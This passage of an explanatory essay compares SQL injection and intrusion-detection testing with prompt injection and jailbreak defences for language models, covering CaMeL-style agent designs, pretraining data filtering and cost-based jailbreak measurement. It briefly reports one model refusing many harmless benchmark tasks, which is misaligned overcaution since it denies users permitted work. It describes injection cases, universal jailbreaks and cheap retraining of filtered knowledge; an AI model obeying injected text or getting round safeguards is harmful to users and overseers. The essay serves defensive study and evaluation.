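*Find the orders of the customer named \_\_\_\_.*

The program pastes the visitor's text into the gap and sends the finished sentence to the database. If the text is "Smith", the database returns Smith's orders. If it is "Smith, and also list every other customer", the database receives one longer command and carries out both halves, because nothing marks where the developer's words end and the visitor's begin.

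A prepared statement sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the text will go, and the database works out the command's structure, which is a search for one surname. The program then supplies the visitor's text as the placeholder's value. Because the structure is already fixed, the database looks for a customer whose surname is the entire phrase "Smith, and also list every other customer", and finds no match.

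This enforces Hansen and Patterson's distinction between a query's meaning and its structure, without guessing whether the text is an attack. Disguising an attack therefore doesn't help, and a customer named O'Brien causes no false alarm, even though SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where text ends. But a placeholder can hold only a value, not a column name, so if visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program has to check their choice against a fixed list.

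A web application firewall (WAF) inspects the text before the program builds the query, so it has to predict how the text will affect the query. Some developers similarly clean up suspicious input inside the application. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls such techniques brittle, hard to enforce at scale and frequently bypassed. A WAF can still block many attacks while developers find and rewrite the unsafe queries, much as the Log4j rules gave developers time to patch. But if nobody rewrites the queries, a single malicious request that gets past the filter is enough to exploit them.

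### A repair from 2004 and a breach in 2023

MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements in 2004. SQL injection attacks did not peak until around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A decade of break-ins then led to better defaults in developers' tools, and he writes that the flaw is now rare in websites.

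The alert from CISA and the FBI is less encouraging. It describes SQL injection as still prevalent in commercial software and notes its place on 2023 lists of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and of the most stubborn ones. The agencies were responding to attacks in 2023, when criminals exploited a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected.

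Neither agency gives a count over time, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The two accounts are compatible, because the flaw can become rare across millions of websites and still do enormous harm when it appears in one product that thousands of organisations have installed.

It persists partly because developers have to apply the repair to every query. A program with 500 safe queries and one unsafe query is still vulnerable. CISA and FBI therefore want software companies to supply their developers with libraries that use prepared statements by default, and to check new code before accepting it. They also point out that customers bear the losses when a company leaves the flaw in, which weakens the company's incentive to look for it. Filters remained useful long after the repair existed because so much software still lacked it.

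### Why a prompt has no placeholder

David C argues that developers who expect an equivalent repair for prompt injection are making a dangerous mistake. In his example, a recruiter's software uses a language model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. As in the shop's database, data has become an instruction. But a database can process commands and values separately, and a prepared statement makes it do so. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, so it has no second input that it can only ever treat as data.

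Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, or try to detect injected instructions. In David C's view, all of these methods add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that has no such distinction built in. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that anyone whose text reaches the model may gain control of all its tools. If they can't accept the worst outcome, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword a request endlessly,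 and against products whose sellers claim they can "stop" prompt injection.

Although the argument shows that a model offers no guarantee, training has greatly reduced how often attacks succeed. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 prompt injection tests on each of five models. With no added protection, the older GPT-4.1 followed the injected instructions in 36.1% of the tests and GPT-5.5 in none. They caution that these attacks were not adapted to the model, and that in a large public competition, attacks succeeded against every leading model included.

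A small failure rate might be acceptable in a film recommender, but it is more serious in an agent that can make payments, because an attacker can keep sending messages until one works. David C's case for designing around the weakness is strongest for such agents.

### Permissions and approval

The simplest such design gives the model fewer powers. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a shop can't issue refunds, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. It could still summarise the email for an employee who is allowed to issue refunds.

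Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that apply it to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
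| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results, but a malicious user can still request any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
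| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the values the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that used the prompt |

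None of them needs to recognise an attack, but each rules out a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such an agent is unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current language models. They think detection filters make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection.

Some actions are too useful to forbid but too risky to leave to the model, so software can hold them until a person approves. The approval has to happen outside the model, because text that can make a model request a payment can also make it report that the customer has already agreed. The person should see the recipient and amount taken directly from the pending payment, not from the model's description of it.

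Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. This is the base-rate problem again. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the approver should accept 9,999 requests for each one they should reject, and will probably stop reading them. Asking for approval only on payments to new recipients, for instance, would leave fewer decisions, each more likely to matter.

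### A plan written before the data arrives

The best-studied of these designs is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. It never reads the untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
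3. When the program needs to extract something from an email or web page, a quarantined model without tools does it.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check this record against a written policy, which, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, returns either "allow" or "deny".

The program resembles a prepared statement because the privileged model fixes its structure first, and untrusted text can only fill the gaps. The policy covers some of the remaining risks, such as a planned email that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

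*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. An October 2026 evaluation by Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss of performance. It also showed that when one agent delegates work to others, protecting every agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. A coordinating agent may paste text from a web page into its instructions for a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats those instructions as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the untrusted text despite CaMeL.

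This is the same mistake as the shop's, with one program pasting data into a command for another, and the repair is similar. In the researchers' "multi-CaMeL", each call from one agent to another has separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

They tested both versions on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, which involve office work, banking, messaging and travel, after dividing the tools among several agents. In each cell below, the first figure is for no CaMeL, the second for CaMeL in each agent and the third for multi-CaMeL:

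| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 91.1% / 84.4% / 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

Average attack success across the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, apparently because the benchmark looked like an attack. Its task figures exclude those refusals, which leaves only 45 tasks, and its loss amounts to three of them.

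The models that gained the most protection also lost the most completed tasks. GPT-4.1 lost more than two-thirds of the tasks it could otherwise complete. GPT-5.5 lost nearly a quarter, although no attack in the test had worked against it even without the protection. For a model like GPT-5.5, the benefit is a guarantee that also covers attacks outside the benchmark, and the test can't measure the value of that guarantee.

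Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost less performance, but not consistently. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%. The model commits to a plan before it reads any data. This provides the protection, but it also caused most of the failures, because the model can't add a step when the data shows that one is needed.

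The guarantee also has limits, because untrusted text can still determine which branch of the plan the program follows, and the current interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies on untrusted data. The researchers tested CaMeL without any policies, so the results don't show how well policies prevent the misuse of data within a valid plan.

### Agents that click and type

Planning ahead is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the next step depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice appearing. These plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with about 52 for plans on AgentDojo.

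They report retaining up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, and a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. The figure was 28% on the first attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience.

The design prevented injected text from adding new actions, but a misleading web page could still steer the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. Policies are also hard to write here because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, whereas "send email" always means the same thing.

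*INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, offers the least favourable evidence. It adapted two controls of this type, one modelled on CaMeL and one called Progent, to agents that work through a computer's command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. Of the added defences, only a model trained to resist injection measurably helped. The paper limits its conclusion to its own adaptations, which may have been weak. Command lines are also an unfavourable setting for these controls, because a single tool can do almost anything, so limiting an agent to that tool restricts it very little.

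*Twin Agent* (2026) is more flexible but gives up the guarantee. One agent explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which acts. The developer can allow longer hints to make the system more useful, but this makes it less secure. In tests, far fewer attacks succeeded and the system kept much of its usefulness, but a stronger attack might fit inside a hint.

### Removing the knowledge

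All these designs assume that the user is trustworthy and the attacker is someone else, so they offer no protection when the user asks the model for help with a weapon. In that case, the closest thing to repairing the system is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Developers use a classifier to find documents about it in the training data and remove them before training.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, the filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing, and it preserved useful abilities. Because the effect was partial, the model would still need a guardrail.

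For models whose weights anyone can download, removing knowledge from the model has an advantage over adding a guardrail, which users can leave out. Users can still train the missing knowledge back in, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of such fine-tuning, on 300 million tokens of text. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, said filtering was more than ten times as effective against fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training.

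A very small cost can still be small after a tenfold increase. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text.

Their own study, whose team included researchers from the institute, examined protein language models. These learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data, and compared them.

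Filtering limited the models' performance mainly on viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions about mutations improved. The filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. However, further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, for under $80 of computing even for the largest model. The institute, or AISI, summarised the finding in October 2026 as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

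The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The $80 excludes the work of finding the data, most of which is public in this field. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, not whether anyone could do harm with them. In separate work on biological models, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that filtered knowledge can be restored with little effort or may never have been fully removed.

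Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the dangerous data. Their results somewhat support controlling the data, since the models learned little about a viral family without examples from it.

A provider that hosts its model is in a better position because it decides who may fine-tune the model and on what data. Even so, a user can paste the missing information into a prompt, or the model may find it with a search tool. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can cut out. The developer could then give the complete model to vetted users and the reduced one to everyone else.

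### Which repairs carry over

SQL injection declined because databases could keep commands and values apart, and because developers lost almost nothing by using that separation. A language model can't keep the two apart internally, but the software around it can. The pattern should therefore recur in a different form, in which developers can prevent injected text from triggering a payment but can't ensure that the model reads the text correctly.

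The second condition is the greater obstacle. A website works just as well with prepared statements, yet SQL injection attacks still peaked six years after MySQL introduced them. An agent under CaMeL completes fewer tasks, which gives developers a reason to put it off. Adoption will probably be slower than it was for prepared statements unless stronger models reduce the loss. It should come first where an agent does a few predictable things with serious consequences, such as issuing refunds. General-purpose assistants are likely to rely on guardrails and training for longer. David C expects a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if developers don't design for the weakness.

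The resemblance is weaker for harmful knowledge. A prepared statement stays in place because an attacker can't rewrite the program that uses it, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. Data filtering should therefore last longest in hosted models, as a second layer behind the guardrail.

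## How filters are tested and what an attack costs

Many operators depend on a filter because they can't repair the system behind it, or haven't yet. They need to know how much protection it gives, and a vendor's figures are a poor guide because the vendor chooses the attacks. Independent testers have compared filters since the late 1990s. Products that did well against known attacks often did much worse when testers disguised those attacks, and tests of guardrails show a similar gap.

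### An artificial air base

In 1998 DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a comparison of intrusion detection systems (IDSs) at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they knew of no earlier evaluation that had tested many systems on the same data and measured both detection and false alarms on realistic traffic.

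The laboratory needed traffic it could share with every participant. Recordings of a real network would have exposed private information unless someone checked and cleaned every email, file transfer and web session. Live attacks could also have damaged the network. The researchers therefore built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base and its connection to the internet. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, edited documents and browsed copies of real websites. The researchers generated the text of some emails from word-pair statistics for about 10,000 real messages.

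They launched more than 300 attacks on this network. The paper's abstract gives the number of different attacks as 38, but its body lists 32 types. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled and used it to tune their systems. They then received two weeks of unlabelled traffic, which included types of attack not seen in the first seven weeks, and had to report every attack they found.

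The best systems detected 63% to 93% of the familiar attacks while raising 10 false alarms a day. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, including some that gave an outsider full control of a computer. Lippmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for ways to detect new attacks instead of extending existing rules.

The evaluation reported detection at a stated number of false alarms, so a system couldn't do well by flagging everything. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system almost unusable if it raised hundreds of false alarms a day, however many attacks it caught. Many later tests of filters don't report the number of false alarms.

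The laboratory ran a second round in 1999 with Windows computers and 58 types of attack, ten of which every system missed. In 2000, John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University argued that the laboratory had never shown that its artificial traffic would cause the same false alarms as real traffic. Without that evidence, the low false alarm rates might not hold outside the test.

In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a more specific fault in the 1999 data. In the test traffic, time-to-live counters of 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks, while most of the harmless packets had 127 or 254. The difference came from how the laboratory had arranged its machines. A system trained on normal traffic could detect attacks by these values, score well, and then fail on a real network. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic, many such detections disappeared.

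### Products that block only the plain attack

Companies that bought commercial filters could consult testing firms such as NSS Labs, which ran products in its own laboratory and sold the results. The simplest test replays published exploits and measures the share the product blocks. This helps find missing signatures, but an attacker can disguise an exploit before sending it.

Filters can perform much worse against disguised attacks than against plain ones. The products that Ptacek and Newsham tested in 1998 and those that Kyöstilä tested in 2014 all recognised a plain attack, so they would have scored full marks on a test without disguises, but nearly all of them missed disguised versions.

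A missed disguise is also worse than a missed exploit, because an attacker can often apply the same disguise to many exploits. NSS Labs came to allow for this by multiplying a product's scores:

effectiveness = exploit block rate × evasion score × stability score.

If a product blocks 95% of exploits and never crashes but scores 50% for evasion, its effectiveness is 47.5%. A plain average of the three scores would be about 82%, which would hide the low evasion score.

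Testing for evasion also put pressure on vendors. In 2011, NSS Labs reported that five of six well-known network firewalls could treat an outside computer as trusted if it opened a connection in an unusual but already documented way. Cisco disputed the finding, while other vendors offered fixes or advised customers to change a setting.

Some vendors objected to the testing itself. CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects individual computers, sued NSS Labs in 2017 to stop it from publishing a test. They settled in 2019, and NSS Labs retracted the result and acknowledged that its test had been incomplete. NSS Labs closed in 2020. The retraction suggests that CrowdStrike's complaint about this test had some merit, but the case also shows that a small testing firm can face an expensive lawsuit over an unfavourable score.

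### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to defeat them. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's trends report of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

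The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given the two models the same result. The hours show that the second developer's safeguards had some effect. But two models are too few to establish an industry trend, and the institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the models and subjects compared.

Protection varied by model, by subject and by request. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. A model that took hours to jailbreak for biological requests often took much less time on other subjects, partly because a developer may train a monitoring classifier for one subject only. The institute also thinks subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to defend, since a strict filter disrupts less legitimate work. Even within one subject, models answered some harmful requests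 without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Their science benchmark scores correlated only weakly with their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, r ≈ 0.31). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a developer puts into its defences. That fits what it saw in testing, although the benchmark comparison doesn't measure effort.

The institute's experts have since succeeded against newer models. According to The Decoder, in 2026 they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including those where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The six hours aren't comparable with the earlier seven because the subject was different.

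OpenAI made a much larger effort for its next family of models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests again.

Even so, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July 2026 launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning some information or privileges that ordinary users lack, so an outsider would probably need longer.

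### What $300 buys

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, tested four companies' leading models in July 2026 and estimated the cost of jailbreaking each. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used publicly known techniques and a few of the group's own. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500. Stonesoft had similarly combined known disguises automatically to test firewalls.

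The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Language models generated the requests, and the researchers then reviewed them, with outside experts checking half. Sending every request with every attack to four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers tested in three stages:

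1. Each attack faced eight requests per subject, and advanced in a subject if it worked on at least four.
2. The surviving attacks faced 24 new requests in that subject, and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests, in one subject.

The results split the models into two groups:

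| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one in 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 was a universal jailbreak, as was about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's choices raised those shares to 77% and 46%, mostly by strengthening attacks on weak points that the random search had already found. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cheapest single result, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5, at $24.

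The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit because the researchers had no successful attack whose cost they could calculate. If a share *p* of all random attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 of them would all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the test can't rule out a success rate slightly below that. The toolkit could produce more than 100 million different attacks, so a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 that work.

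The test may also have found jailbreaks without counting them. An automated grader scored the answers, and the researchers checked it against human judgements of 600 answers. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fail the 75% requirement. Grok 4.5's count of zero universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the grader may have made most of its mistakes on borderline answers. Missed successes can't easily explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because those counts also cover cyber requests, where the grader missed only 11.4%.

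A more serious limit is that the researchers fixed each attack in advance. They excluded methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses, because running such a search for every combination would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. That helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks in the same month that OpenAI reported successful jailbreaks by the UK institute, whose experts could adapt their attacks and had better access.

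The ranking has some independent support. The application security company F5 (2026) ranks Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its security leaderboard.

### A minimum for safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. Under the standard, a model's defences should stop known and easily discovered versions of listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues included only attacks that companies can already resist with published methods, so failing means that a competitor has already solved the problem. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure.

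FAR.AI's standard is better designed than the card industry's original rule, which a company could satisfy by installing a web application firewall even if the firewall stopped nothing. FAR.AI's standard sets the required result and leaves the method to the developer. FAR.AI suggests governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

All 360 requests in the standard are harmful, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would do very well on chemical weapons. The standard needs a matching test of harmless requests, like the one in the Lincoln Laboratory evaluation. Testers should also keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, because the list of techniques is public and developers can train against it directly. Timm and colleagues plan to update the standard as attacks and defences change.

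### Why a price says more than a pass rate

Tests that don't report the price of an attack usually report the percentage of attacks that a model refuses. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't show how much harder an attacker would have to work against Astra.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

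1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>.

Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% makes *q* 8.5%, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 59% of the time, and an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average for the first success. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, with a refusal rate of 59%, at least one of ten attempts almost always succeeds, and the first success would take between two and three attempts on average. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, a prompt that failed once will often fail again, but attackers also learn from failures. In either case, a refusal rate that looks high can still add little work for the attacker.

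The percentage also depends on which attacks the tester included. A developer can raise it by blocking those attacks one by one, but an attacker needs only one that still works. Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave very different results: the model refused only 59% of the attacks in OpenAI's set, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The tests used different attacks, and OpenAI's figure appears to measure the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI tested the complete service, including its classifiers.

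MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes an industry benchmark that reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. The gap separates the effect of jailbreaks from the model's general willingness to answer harmful questions. But it is an average over a chosen set of attacks and does not measure the time or money an attacker would need.

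A price can also account for reuse. If a universal jailbreak costs *F* to find and *v* each time someone uses it, the average cost of *k* uses is

*F*/*k* + *v*.

If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find, 1,000 people who share it would pay $14 each. Once the provider detects and blocks it, they have to pay for another search. Quick detection can therefore protect a model as much as a stronger classifier does, but a test that ends with the first success doesn't measure how quickly the provider detects a jailbreak.

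Estimates of what an attack costs also have weaknesses. A successful attack proves that the cost was no more than the tester spent, but a failed search sets a minimum only for the method tried, and another method might cost less. FAR.AI's figures assume the attacker already has its toolkit, so they are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. A criminal might have to build the tools and replace accounts that the provider closed. Estimates also become outdated when someone publishes a better method or a more capable model automates the search.

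A cheap jailbreak does not necessarily make a weapon cheap. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help someone who followed them. The UK institute gives the same caveat about its results. These prices measure the strength of the safeguard, and estimating the danger requires separate evidence about how much the model can help a novice.

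### Rewards for outsiders

A bounty programme invites outsiders to attack a system and pays them if they succeed. In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of a new way to break it. If a company offers a reward and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs more than the reward, at least for the people who considered trying.

In Anthropic's programmes, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak depended heavily on who took part. Its public challenge in 2025 produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, while selected red-teamers later reported an average of 27 hours for each one they found against a similar design. The 3,700 hours include all the failed work, much of it by people with little experience. The 27-hour average leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing, so it describes a skilled attacker who succeeds. A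 buyer who saw only one of these numbers could badly misjudge the safeguard.

An unclaimed reward can also make a filter look more secure than it is. No participant in Anthropic's later programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage classifier, but experts outside the programme did. They may have had better tools, or reasons other than the reward to keep trying.

In 2026, an AI agent recorded a 0.00% attack success rate in testing before an outside researcher succeeded against it. Anyone who reports a zero rate should therefore also give the number of attempts, the skill of the testers and whether they could adapt their attacks.

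### Who may test

Researchers could study a firewall in their own lab, but they can test a hosted guardrail only through the provider's service. Outsiders who test one this way, as FAR.AI did, can't easily tell which layer stopped an attack.

Independent researchers face further obstacles. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reporting channels that differ between companies and confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from publishing their findings. Trying to obtain harmful answers also violates the companies' usage policies, and their legal protection for people who report ordinary security flaws often excludes jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation would benefit from easier access, but Barton-Cooper also writes from experience as an independent researcher.

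Government testers can get deeper access, but only if the companies agree. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies can't be left to assess themselves.

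That access became uncertain in September. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British testers until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

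The US government reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times reported this on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the same day that pre-release testing would continue. He was "very confident" of access to the latest models, but said a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

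The institute's access depended on two companies and a foreign government, any of which could withhold it for reasons unrelated to the quality of the institute's tests. The public may not learn when a test is missing. When asked in January 2026 which developers had provided models before release, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, is still working with the developer on a fix, or never received the model.

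A developer could reduce this uncertainty by stating in each model's safety report who tested the safeguards, for how long, with what access, and whether they retested the version released to the public. Retesting matters because a provider can change a guardrail at any time. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 may have closed the gap that the institute found, but the institute couldn't confirm this.

### Why fixed tests will keep flattering guardrails

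Early tests made firewalls look better than they were because testers chose the attacks in advance, while real attackers could keep changing theirs. Artificial traffic could add to the error. Guardrail tests have both problems because developers and testers rely heavily on prepared lists of harmful prompts, often written by other language models, and attackers can try prompts that aren't on those lists.

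GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in a large fixed test, but experts who could adapt their attacks broke it in each round of testing before launch. Skilled testers with enough time will probably also break other models that lead rankings based on fixed tests. Fixed tests are still worth running because they expose, with little effort, the models that a beginner could break.

Guardrail test results go out of date more easily than firewall results, and the tests are harder to repeat. A firewall result applied to a particular version, which a customer could keep or replace, but a guardrail can change overnight without users noticing. Firewall testers could also repeat a test on the copy they had, whereas guardrail testers need continued access to the provider's service. Regular retesting by people the developer can't exclude would address both problems, but as of October 2026 the UK institute's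 access still depended on voluntary agreements.

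## Where language models differ from web servers

A language model can refuse a request, and disguising the request can make the model's answer worse. A web server has no way to judge the intent behind a request, and a disguised attack that reaches it does as much damage as a plain one. Model providers can also observe more of their attackers' work than most firewall owners could, and attackers and defenders can both use AI to do much of their work. Any of these differences could make the history of firewalls a misleading guide to guardrails.

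### Disguises that make the answer worse

A disguised SQL injection that works returns the same data as a plain one. A language model may answer less accurately when it has to decode a request and perhaps disguise its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four choices each, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Since guessing would score 25%, the second attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing.

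Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a model's accuracy is *a*<sub>0</sub> normally and *a*<sub>1</sub> under attack, the tax is

(*a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>)/*a*<sub>0</sub>,

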